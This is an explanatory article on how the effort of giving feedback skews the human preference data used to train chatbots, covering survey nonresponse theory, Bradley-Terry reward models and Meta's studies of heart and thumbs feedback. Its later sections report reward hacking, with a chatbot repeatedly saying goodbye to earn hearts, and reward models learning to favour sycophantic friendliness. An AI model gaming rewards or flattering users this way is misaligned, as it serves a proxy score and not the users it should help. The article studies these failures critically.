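# How the effort of giving feedback, and of explaining it, biases the human preference data used to train AI

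## How preference data is collected and what it costs the people who give it

Preference data consists of preference labels, which are recorded human judgments that one AI model's answer is better than another, or that a single answer is good or bad. Developers use these labels to train chatbots and to rank them. Some labels come from annotators, people whom a company pays or recruits to judge model outputs. Others come from ordinary users, who give feedback while using a chatbot for their own purposes.

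Tapping a thumbs-up icon may take a second, while reading two long answers and writing down why one is worse may take several minutes. The time, effort and attention needed to record a judgment are called friction. Friction makes preference data scarcer and so more expensive to collect. It can also bias the data, because some people are more willing than others to make the effort, and the same person may judge differently when judging takes more work.

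Developers accept the expense because many tasks have no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't mark the answer when Lambert asks students which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, as he does in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one. Ranking by preference has also become a business. By Lambert's account, Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, reached revenue of about $100 million a year in 2026, about eight months after it began selling such comparisons to companies.

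### From a choice to a trained model

Developers usually train models on preference labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard around the time ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI used it to build a model called InstructGPT.

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article. The language model produces two or more answers, and an annotator marks which is better. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how well people would like the answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the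 training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

No annotator labels anything in that last stage. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the human judgments, with comparisons on some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model then scored outputs in their place on another 31,000. If the contractors' labels were biased, the reward model would learn the bias as part of what people like, and training would push the language model towards it.

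Training has since grown longer, and by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some methods also optimise the language model directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. Training on human preferences still relies on people's choices.

Turning a pile of choices into scores takes a formula, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

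P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward score as an absolute measure of quality.

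Training uses the formula to estimate the unknown scores from the recorded choices. For each choice, the procedure calculates its probability under the current scores, then adjusts the scores to make that probability higher. It adjusts them more when the choice was less probable.

The formula assumes that each answer has a single hidden score, the same for every annotator, and that a label is a noisy reading of those scores. It also assumes that annotators make mistakes often when the scores are close and rarely when they are far apart, and that only the scores make them favour one answer over the other. It has no term for the order of the answers on the screen, for tiredness, or for how much typing a choice would lead to. It covers only recorded choices, so it leaves out readers who looked at both answers and closed the window without choosing.

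Researchers who use the model treat its single score as a simplification of human psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as a deliberately minimal, tractable way to get from labels to optimisation, without claiming that human values are really a single number. Lambert says more bluntly that preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular (a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), and that the score also reflects the interface the annotator used.

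Some early uses of the formula did allow for mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game players on human choices between short video clips, and they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however much the clips differ in estimated reward. But it also assumes that mistakes favor both options equally, and mistakes that come from effort may favor one. If one button opens a text box and the other does not, people may mistakenly choose the one that takes less effort more often, and the reward model will be trained on those mistakes as if they were preferences.

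### What the person has to do

The design that requires the least effort is an optional thumbs up or thumbs down beneath a single answer. Each rating provides one bit of information, and users don't have to compare answers. Some training methods can use these ratings directly, but users very rarely give them.

Choosing between two answers takes more effort, since the person has to read both. ChatGPT shows some users two versions side by side. Arena's visitors can declare a tie, but Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their contractors to mark ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, counting each as half a vote for each clip, and discarded only the pairs that the person could not compare.

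*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes trying marks from 1 to 10, which carry more information than comparisons, and abandoning them. Two good annotators would often agree on the order of the answers but use the scale differently, which made it hard to tell a careless annotator from a strict one.

The battery of ratings comes next in effort. The best-known historical example is the InstructGPT labelling screen. The contractor read an answer, gave it an overall mark from 1 to 7, and then answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. The full list had eleven of these questions, although the fields changed during the project. After rating every answer, the contractor ranked them all from best to worst. Each prompt came with four to nine answers, so a contractor who faced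 the whole list would have filled in 48 to 108 fields before starting to rank. The ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since putting nine answers in order gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

*HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from about 200 annotators in the United States, used ratings without ranking. Annotators scored each answer alone on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. Rating four answers, the number used in *HelpSteer*, took 20 scores, while comparing every pair would have taken six comparisons. The paper defends ratings as more scalable because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, while the number of ratings grows only in proportion to it. Ratings do grow more slowly, but with five attributes they require fewer judgments only when there are more than eleven answers.

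Annotators who give a written reason for their choice have to write as well as read. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a current example from the chip company Nvidia. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers. They chose among six grades, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither as valid, and they justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The dataset has over 40,000 samples, each judged at first by three to five people. An average sample has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of 1,700 characters each, so the annotator has roughly a thousand words of English to read before writing a reason. A project has a rationale requirement if it counts a judgment only when a reason comes with it.

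The most laborious designs have people edit the answer. For the companion dataset in *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write 50 to 250 words of feedback on each answer, in English even when the answer was in another language. A separate group then rewrote the answers in line with the feedback and summarized their changes. Early on, though, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. Those edits shortened the answer by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the feedback lengthened it by about 33. The researchers attributed the shortening partly to the editors' own opinions and partly to deleting text being easier than writing it. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

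### Minutes and money

Few papers report how long their annotators take. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gives times for passages of fiction and their summaries, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for chatbot answers. In the 2026 study, 32 professional annotators first chose between two answers, with a neutral option, and later watched a replay of their screen and explained each choice aloud.

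| Task | Average time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two video clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | Christiano and colleagues |
| Choose between two chatbot answers | 56–57 seconds | He and colleagues |
| Choose between two summaries of a passage | 1.5 minutes, plus 2.5 minutes of reading | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* |
| Write a summary of the passage | 4 minutes, plus 2.5 minutes of reading | *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* |
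| Explain a choice between chatbot answers aloud | 4.6–5.1 minutes | He and colleagues |

Explaining took about five times as long as choosing. Talking through a replay is more thorough than typing two sentences, so the ratio for a short written reason is probably lower, but none of these papers measured it. With the book passages, reading took longer than comparing, so the researchers usually collected three comparisons per passage. This cut the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison, but made the labels more alike than independent ones would be.

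Figures for pay are harder to find than figures for time. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that three annotators, recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific to judge personalised chatbot answers, earned an estimated $18 an hour. At that rate, a choice like those He and colleagues timed would cost about 28 cents, and a spoken explanation about $1.45. Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown away while buyer and vendor settle what they want. Users who rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, or fill in a feedback form, also spend time but are not paid for it.

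OpenAI sent the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire about their work. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and six found the work repetitive. Contractors who disliked the job may have been less likely to reply, in which case the results make the team look more satisfied than it was.

### Labelling as a kind of survey

Survey researchers have worried about that sort of problem for decades. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that survey research findings should carry over to AI, because labelling is much like answering a survey. In both, a person sees a question and picks from a set of options. The InstructGPT screen looks much like a web questionnaire.

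They start from a standard account of how people answer, which has four steps. Take an annotator who must say which of two answers about a tax form is more helpful:

- Comprehension: understanding the question and the options, including what "helpful" is supposed to cover.
- Retrieval: calling up relevant information, such as what the annotator knows about tax and what the first answer said.
- Integration: putting this together into a judgment.
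- Mapping: fitting the judgment to the buttons on offer, for instance deciding whether it amounts to "better" or "slightly better".

People can go back a step, and each step can go wrong. Each step also takes work, which survey researchers call burden, meaning the friction that respondents experience.

One response to burden is satisficing, which means saving effort by giving a good enough answer instead of the best one possible. Eye-tracking studies show that survey respondents told to select all that apply from a list do not read all the options, and such shortcuts become more common as the questionnaire gets longer. Others agree with whatever statement they are shown, or tick the same column all the way down a grid. Some give a false answer to avoid the follow-up questions a true one would trigger, which is called motivated misreporting.

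Respondents can also decline to answer, either by leaving a question blank but continuing the task (item nonresponse) or by quitting partway through (break-off). In labelling, the equivalents are skipping a field and abandoning a batch. Researchers can see these gaps if they keep a record of them, whereas a satisficed answer looks like any other. Paradata, which are records of how someone answered, such as time on screen and scrolling, can hint at satisficing. They require no extra effort from annotators because the software logs them in the background.

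Annotators may not even have an opinion to retrieve, because people often form one on the spot from cues in the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument about RLHF as a whole in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In two datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts therefore depend substantially on whose labels are kept, but the flips do not by themselves show that the new verdicts are right, since the inconsistent annotators may also hold different beliefs from the rest.

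Eckman and colleagues concede real differences between answering surveys and labelling data. Survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when the questions run out, whereas labellers answer the same question repeatedly, often until they decide to stop. Respondents are mostly asked about themselves, while labellers mostly judge something else, although preference labels are closer to survey answers because they are opinions. Pollsters want to know what share of a population holds a view, whereas developers want patterns from which a model can predict labels for unseen cases.

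Surveys are still a useful comparison for labelling, but there are limits to what one can borrow from them. Much of what the comparison suggests about labelling is still hypothesis, supported by a modest number of labelling experiments. Labelling work has no fixed end, which probably makes quitting harder to study than in a survey, where anyone who stops before the last question has visibly quit early. Hired annotators have also been screened in ways that survey respondents have not. OpenAI picked its contractors partly for how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. An effect found in a household survey may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in a labelling team.

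### Selection and measurement

According to Eckman and colleagues, the two activities also both need accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population. Friction can reduce either accuracy or representativeness. It can affect which judgments are recorded (selection) and the content of those that are (measurement).

Selection can make the less popular answer win even when every vote is sincere. Suppose 100 people read answers A and B, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. Recording a preference takes some effort, and the people who prefer B are more willing to make it, so 20% of them vote, compared with 10% of those who prefer A. The record then shows eight votes for B and six for A.

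Now suppose that all 100 people record a choice but must explain it, and that 15 of the 60 who like A pick B because its merits are easier to put into words. B wins again, by 55 to 45, this time because of measurement error rather than missing responses. The Bradley-Terry formula gives B the higher score when fitted to either record, and ten times as many participants would only make the error look more certain.

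The remedies differ, though. In the first case, an analyst who knew the two response rates could recover the 60–40 split by giving each vote for A twice the weight of each vote for B. In the second case, everyone has answered, so there is no missing group to weight up, and the fix has to start with how the question is asked. A single form can cause both problems, as when a compulsory text box drives some people away and leads others to choose the answer they can defend. Researchers can't separate the two effects from the finished labels alone; they have to vary the form at random and count the people who leave.

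## How missing judgments bias the ones that remain

Suppose that 1,000 users each read answers A and B, and that 600 prefer A while 400 prefer B. A button lets them record their choice, but only 1% of the users who prefer A press it, compared with 3% of those who prefer B. The developer can expect six labels for A and twelve for B, so A gets 33% of the labels even though 60% of users prefer it. Survey researchers call this kind of selection error nonresponse bias.

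### A formula for the bias

The standard formula uses response propensity, the probability that a given person records a given judgment. In the example it is 0.01 for a user who prefers A and 0.03 for a user who prefers B. Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, a guideline for survey researchers, give the bias of an average calculated from respondents alone:

bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

Here y is a user's judgment, which is 1 if the user prefers A and 0 if the user prefers B. Its average over all 1,000 users is A's true share, 0.6. Each user's response propensity is p, and the average propensity, p̄, equals the expected response rate of 18 labels from 1,000 users, or 0.018. Cov(p, y) is the covariance of p and y. It is negative when users who prefer B are more likely on average to respond, as they are here.

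The covariance is the average of p × y over all users minus the product of the averages of p and y. Users who prefer B add nothing to the first average because their y is 0, so that average is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The product of the two averages is 0.018 × 0.6 = 0.0108. The covariance is therefore −0.0048, and dividing it by the average of p, 0.018, gives −0.267. A's recorded share is about 27 percentage points too low, which matches the label counts.

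With only 18 labels, chance would also typically shift A's share by about 11 points either way from one batch of users to the next. More users would reduce that variation but not the bias.

An older formula calculates the bias by multiplying the nonresponse rate by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. In the example, 98.2% of users don't respond, and A's share is 33.3% among respondents and 60.5% among nonrespondents, which again gives a bias of −26.7 points. This formula is based on two fixed groups of people. The propensity version is better suited to studying friction because it allows for a person who would tap an icon but ignore a long form.

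What friction does to the bias depends on whom it deters:

| Situation | Response rate, users who prefer A | Response rate, users who prefer B | Expected labels for A and B | Overall response rate | A's recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 3% | 6 and 12 | 1.8% | 33% |
| Friction halves both rates | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3 and 6 | 0.9% | 33% |
| Friction mostly deters users who prefer A | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2 and 6 | 0.72% | 17% |
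| Friction mostly deters users who prefer B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3 and 2 | 0.5% | 60% |

The bias depends only on the ratio of the two response rates. The true odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, and users who prefer A respond a third as often as those who prefer B, so the recorded odds are 0.5, or one label for A to every two for B. Halving both rates leaves the bias unchanged because it halves both the covariance and the average propensity. Cutting the rates to 0.2% for users who prefer A and 1.5% for those who prefer B loses only slightly more labels than halving them, but A's share drops to 17%. When both rates fall to 0.5%, the overall response rate is the lowest in the table, but the bias is zero.

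The developer, however, sees only six labels favoring A and twelve favoring B. The same labels could also have come from 333 users who prefer A and 667 who prefer B, all responding at 1.8%, or from 900 users who prefer A, responding at 0.67%, and 100 who prefer B, responding at 12%. Inverse propensity weighting, which weights the labels to correct for who responded, requires response rates that the developer cannot calculate from the labels alone.

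*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the same problem in a model of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where many combinations of quality and response rates fit the counts equally well. The researchers simulated sparse feedback on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality of each answer and making the chance of a rating depend on topic and satisfaction. A plain average of the simulated ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Because the researchers chose the response rates, these figures show how large the error could be but don't measure it in real users.

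### Why the response rate is a poor guide

Survey sponsors and academic journals often require a minimum response rate. US government guidelines call for an analysis of nonresponse bias when an agency expects a rate below 80%, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013). Such rules would make good sense if respondents always differed from nonrespondents by the same amount, because raising the response rate would then always reduce the bias.

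In 2006 the survey methodologist Robert Groves reviewed studies that estimated nonresponse bias and found that it was often present. According to Koch and Blohm, much of the variation in bias was between estimates from the same survey. A survey's overall response rate can't explain that variation, because it is the same for every estimate. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies designed to measure the bias, Groves and Peytcheva found very little correlation between its size and the nonresponse rate.

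Researchers have also run the same survey with more and less effort to get responses. Keeter and colleagues (2006) compared a five-day telephone survey, which had a 25% response rate, with a longer and more rigorous one that reached 50%. Of 84 comparisons, 77 showed no statistically detectable difference, and the other seven differed by 4 to 8 percentage points. In Germany, a supplement to the 2008 General Social Survey raised the response rate from 40% to 63%, and the estimates changed for only a few variables.

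Yet even a survey with a higher response rate than any of Keeter's can be quite inaccurate. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the national census, which 97% of people answered. Part of such a gap may come from differences in how the question was asked, but people in poor health may also be less able or willing to take part.

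Volunteering is a clearer case, because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys. As response rates have fallen, volunteers have probably become a larger share of respondents. The National Research Council notes that the difference also appears within demographic groups, so weighting by age or sex can't remove it. The Pew Research Center found that phone polls overstated participation in sports or recreation organisations by about 16 points, while low response did not substantially bias estimates of partisanship or religious affiliation.

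If people press a feedback button because the model made a mistake, the ratings might give a poor estimate of how often it makes mistakes but still a fair picture of which writing style users like.

A low response rate still matters because it allows a larger bias. If 18 of 1,000 users respond and six choose A, A's true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 98.8%, depending on what the other 982 prefer. If half the users responded and A had the same 33% share of the labels, the range would narrow to between 17% and 67%. The surveys that Keeter and colleagues compared had response rates of 25% and 50%, so their reassuring results don't necessarily apply to a button that one user in fifty presses.

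Pressing reluctant people to respond can also lower data quality. In two large US household surveys, Fricker and Tourangeau (2010) found that people who were less likely to respond gave worse data on some measures, such as how often they skipped questions or rounded numbers. A developer who pushes users to rate answers may therefore reduce some selection error but add measurement error.

### What makes people take part

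Propensity to respond and judgment can be correlated in two ways. The judgment itself may affect whether someone responds. For example, people who read poorly are less likely to complete a written survey about literacy. Or something else may affect both. People who are interested in politics are more willing to answer an election survey and also vote differently from those who aren't.

Eckman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to annotators. A keen cyclist may be more willing to label photos of possible bike-lane violations, and more likely to see a violation in an unclear photo. They expect this bias to affect RLHF more than object labelling, because RLHF labels are opinions, which probably vary more from person to person.

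*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) gives one of the best-known explanations of why some people are more willing than others to take part in surveys. A request to take part has many features, such as its topic, length, sponsor and any payment. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to a given person, and its salience is how much the request draws attention to it. A feature affects the decision only if it is salient. The same feature can attract one person and repel another.

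Groves, Singer and Corning tested the theory with cash payments, which raised participation, but by less among people who were already likely to take part out of community involvement. They concluded that serious nonresponse error arises when people who give different weight to a feature of the request also differ on what the survey measures. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* uses the theory to predict that people interested in a survey's topic will cooperate more readily, and that payment will narrow the gap between them and everyone else.

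Boyle, Berman and colleagues (2019), in *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys*, asked nearly 2,000 members of a mobile survey panel how likely they were to answer government surveys on topics they had rated as important or unimportant. Among those who considered the topic very important, 47% said they definitely would, compared with 6% of those who considered it not important at all. Assuming that 90% of the "definitely" group and 45% of the "probably" group would follow through, the researchers estimated response rates of 58% and 10% for the two groups. These are stated intentions from people who had already joined a panel, so the real rates could differ a good deal.

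On this theory, the wording of a feedback request could change who responds. "Help us improve" would appeal to users who like to contribute, while "Report a problem" would attract users with a complaint. If these two groups prefer different answers, changing the label would change the preference data even if the chatbot and its users stayed the same.

Singer (2011), in *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, argues that people take part in surveys when they judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, whether they think it over or decide in an instant. In a national face-to-face survey, asking people to sign a consent form lowered the response rate by about seven percentage points.

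Whether a feature deters people from responding can depend on the setting. Singer and colleagues reviewed 64 experiments on promises of confidentiality. Strong promises improved response or data quality in more than 70% of the experiments on sensitive topics, but in only about a third of those on other topics. When the topic is harmless, an elaborate promise may make people expect intrusive questions. A long privacy notice beside a feedback button might have the same effect, though none of these experiments involved rating a chatbot.

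### Strong feelings and the cost of responding

A simple model quantifies this trade-off between benefit and effort. Each user has a strength of feeling about the two answers, measured by how many seconds of effort they would spend to record a preference. A user responds if they would spend more seconds than responding takes.

In the running example, suppose 1% of the users who prefer A would spend more than five seconds on feedback, and 0.2% would spend more than a minute. Among those who prefer B, suppose the figures are 3% and 1.5%. A then gets 33% of the labels if feedback is a button that takes five seconds, and 17% if it is a form that takes a minute. Switching from the button to the form loses four-fifths of the respondents who prefer A but only half of those who prefer B, because a larger share of B's respondents feel strongly.

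In this model, requiring more effort always removes the respondents with the weakest feelings, so those who remain feel more strongly on average. This doesn't always change A's share of the responses. If strength of feeling has the same distribution among users who prefer A and users who don't, both groups drop out at the same rate and A keeps its true 60%, however much effort responding takes. If the groups start with different response rates but shrink by the same proportion, the existing bias doesn't change.

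A longer form increases the bias if users who prefer one option give up faster than users who prefer the other. Suppose the number of users willing to complete the form halves with every extra ten seconds among those who prefer A, and with every extra twenty seconds among those who prefer B. Each twenty seconds added to the form then doubles the ratio of B judgments to A judgments.

The average rating of a single answer can be correct even when the ratings behind it are unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 users would rate an answer on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, with 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100 of them choosing each score in order. If only the users at the two ends care enough to respond, the average is still zero, but every recorded rating is extreme. A developer would conclude that the answer divides people sharply, even though 400 users have no view either way. Ratings like these also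 don't show the small differences between a fair answer and a good one.

People also respond for reasons other than their feelings, which limits the model. Annotators paid per item have a reason to judge pairs that don't interest them. Some users may rate answers out of habit or a wish to help. In Singer's analysis, the risks and benefits people saw in a survey, together with their age, sex and education, accounted for only 18% of the variation in their willingness to join it. If people's reasons for responding are mostly unrelated to the answers, friction will reduce the number of labels without much changing the mix.

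Giving feedback also takes more effort for some people than for others. A doctor who spots a dangerous error in a medical answer may feel strongly about it but not report it because a patient is waiting. If the people with the strongest opinions are also the busiest, the effort of giving feedback can keep those opinions out of the data.

When strength of feeling determines who responds, and it differs between the two sides, the labels are "missing not at random". This means whether a judgment is missing depends on the judgment itself, even among people who match on every characteristic the developer has recorded. Balancing the respondents by country or age would then leave at least part of the bias.

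### What a reward model learns from the labels that remain

The same selection also affects the Bradley-Terry scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the model can give each answer a positive strength e^r, where r is the answer's score. The true odds of A being preferred over B are then e^(r_A) / e^(r_B).

Let q_A be the probability that a user who prefers A records the choice, and q_B the same probability for a user who prefers B. Multiplying each preference by its chance of reaching the data gives the odds of A among the recorded labels:

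recorded odds of A = (q_A × e^(r_A)) / (q_B × e^(r_B))

Taking logarithms turns the odds into a gap between two scores:

recorded gap = (r_A + log q_A) − (r_B + log q_B)

This is a Bradley-Terry gap with each score r replaced by r + log q. In the running example, the true gap is log 1.5, or 0.41 in favour of A. The difference in response rates adds log(0.01/0.03), or −1.10, so the reward model learns a gap of −0.69 and ranks B higher. When the friction cuts the response rates to 0.2% for A and 1.5% for B, the learned gap becomes −1.61.

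A theorem by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, supports the last step. They show that Bradley-Terry scores can represent a set of comparisons if and only if the odds for each pair are a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each answer. Here each answer's number is q × e^r. They also prove that, when such scores exist, the best fit reproduces the preferences in the recorded data. The formula r + log q applies their result to missing labels, which their paper does not discuss.

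The derivation assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that every recorded choice is sincere, and that every q is above zero. It also needs plenty of data and a reward model flexible enough to reach the best fit. The least realistic assumption is that, for a given prompt, q depends only on the winning answer. In practice, people may also respond because the losing answer was terrible, or because one answer was much better than the other.

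People may skip comparing two answers because both are long. If they are equally likely to skip whichever answer they prefer, the missing judgments don't change the measured gap in preference between the two. But pairs of long answers still become rarer in the data, and Pukdee and colleagues show that training weights each pair by how often it appears. A reward model that can't fit every pair will therefore fit pairs of short answers better.

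If a bad answer raises the chance that people respond when it loses by some factor, its learned score falls by the logarithm of that factor. When the chance of a response depends on the pair in a way that isn't a product of one factor for each answer, no set of scores fits the data exactly, so training finds the closest approximation.

The threshold model is an example of this. Suppose each user's preference for A over B varies around the true gap d as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and users respond only when the difference in either direction exceeds a threshold c, set by the effort of responding. The odds that a recorded judgment favors A are then (1 + e^(c+d)) / (1 + e^(c−d)). When c is zero, these are the true odds. As c rises, they approach the square of the true odds, so the learned gap approaches twice its true size. In the limit, a 60% preference for A would appear as 69%.

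Under these assumptions, friction exaggerates the majority's preference but never reverses it. For a 60% majority to appear as 33%, as in the running example, the minority must feel more strongly, or find responding easier, than the Bradley-Terry model allows.

When q does depend on the winner, reinforcement learning rewards answers partly for getting the people who like them to respond. If an answer's supporters are three times as likely to respond as its rival's, its score rises by 1.10 points relative to the rival's. An answer that started level with its rival would gain the same lead by winning 75% of unbiased comparisons. So an answer that a few users like enough to press a button can outscore one that more users prefer without giving feedback.

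How much this error matters depends on the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. Training usually maximises the reward minus β times the distance from the original model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Adding log q to the reward multiplies each answer's probability by a further q^(1/β) before rescaling. If one answer has twice the q of another, its probability relative to the other rises fourfold when β is 0.5 and about a thousandfold when β is 0.1. Real training usually stops short of that ideal, but a weak penalty still leaves more room for the error to grow.

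Signals that require no deliberate feedback have the same problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study actions such as copying an answer in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. In their model, the probability of a copy is the probability that the user is satisfied multiplied by the probability that a satisfied user copies the answer. They point out that users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Suppose that factual answers satisfy 60% of users, half of whom copy them, while conversational replies satisfy 90%, of whom 5% copy them. The copy rates are 30% and 4.5%, so a reward model that treated copying as approval would favour the factual answers by a wide margin, even though they satisfy fewer users.

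## Feedback that chatbot users volunteer

The response rates in the examples so far are hypothetical, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a real one from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. About one answer in a thousand gets a Love reaction, which users give to an answer they like by holding a finger on it and picking a heart.

Users give far more hearts in conversations where they bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. They often leave a heart as a conversation ends.

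### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal because Meta's users leave enough of them, their meaning is clear, and users who leave them tend to come back. Among new users, a rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts people sent on their first day. But people who like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so earning more hearts would not necessarily keep more users.

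The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer had a heart. They made hearts 10% of the million training examples, instead of 0.1%, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Collecting those 100,000 hearts at one per thousand messages would take about 100 million messages. Raising the share of hearts multiplies every answer's odds of a heart by the same factor, about 111, so it doesn't change the order of the answers or correct for who leaves hearts.

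A label of 0 could come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who liked it but didn't react. The reward model therefore learned how likely an answer was to both please a user and prompt them to leave a heart. It sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns down a request, even when it should refuse. The researchers tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

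The reward model predicted hearts well. When one answer had a heart and another didn't, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten past versions of the chatbot also correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. Both checks use hearts as the standard, so they can't show whether hearts represent what most users like.

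Users rate single answers, whereas reward models usually learn from pairs. To test the effect of this difference, the team ran another experiment in which they took an existing set of paired preferences and kept one answer from each pair. Accuracy fell by only 3%. However, they chose which answers to keep at random, so the result doesn't account for users being selective about which answers they rate.

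The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
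| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The share of answers that received a heart rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%, but the real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation assumes that prompts are independent and one user can send many. Even the larger gain amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million answers. More than 99.8% of answers still got no heart, and the heart rate doesn't show what the users who received those answers thought of the change.

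The trained chatbots wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where they were already common. The chatbots also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, perhaps because users were thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation. The reward model learned to score the goodbye itself highly, and the chatbot trained with the larger weight sometimes responded to gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly.

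This is reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Han and colleagues limited it by choosing the smaller weight, and suggested rewarding an answer for hearts only when it also scores well for helpfulness.

### Shortcuts in thumbs data

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found related problems in another Meta product, which lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user actions, including thumbs up, thumbs down and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They describe four biases that make these predictions unsafe to use directly as a reward, but don't say how large each one is.

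One bias comes from when users give feedback. Suppose a user asks for a birthday message and the chatbot asks who it is for. The user answers, then gives the finished message a thumbs up. The question made the message better but got no rating. Over many conversations, thumbs-up ratings go to concrete answers rather than clarifying questions, so the reward model learns to score wordy answers higher than clarifying questions. A chatbot trained on those scores would tend to write the birthday message without asking who it was for.

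Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The reward model can then score an answer highly for being friendly, whether or not it was useful. Nie and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

The share of ratings that are thumbs up also varies by type of task. Suppose users rate 100 romantic role-play answers and 100 image-generation answers, and give a thumbs up to 90 of the role-play answers but only 50 of the image answers. A reward model could learn to recognise role-play and score all of it higher, without learning anything about the quality of the answers. Given a random liked answer and a random disliked one, and guessing when both came from the same type of task, it would still pick the liked one 74% of the time.

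The fourth bias comes from earlier turns in the conversation. A user who is already enjoying the conversation may give a mediocre answer a thumbs up, so the reward model can learn to detect the user's mood.

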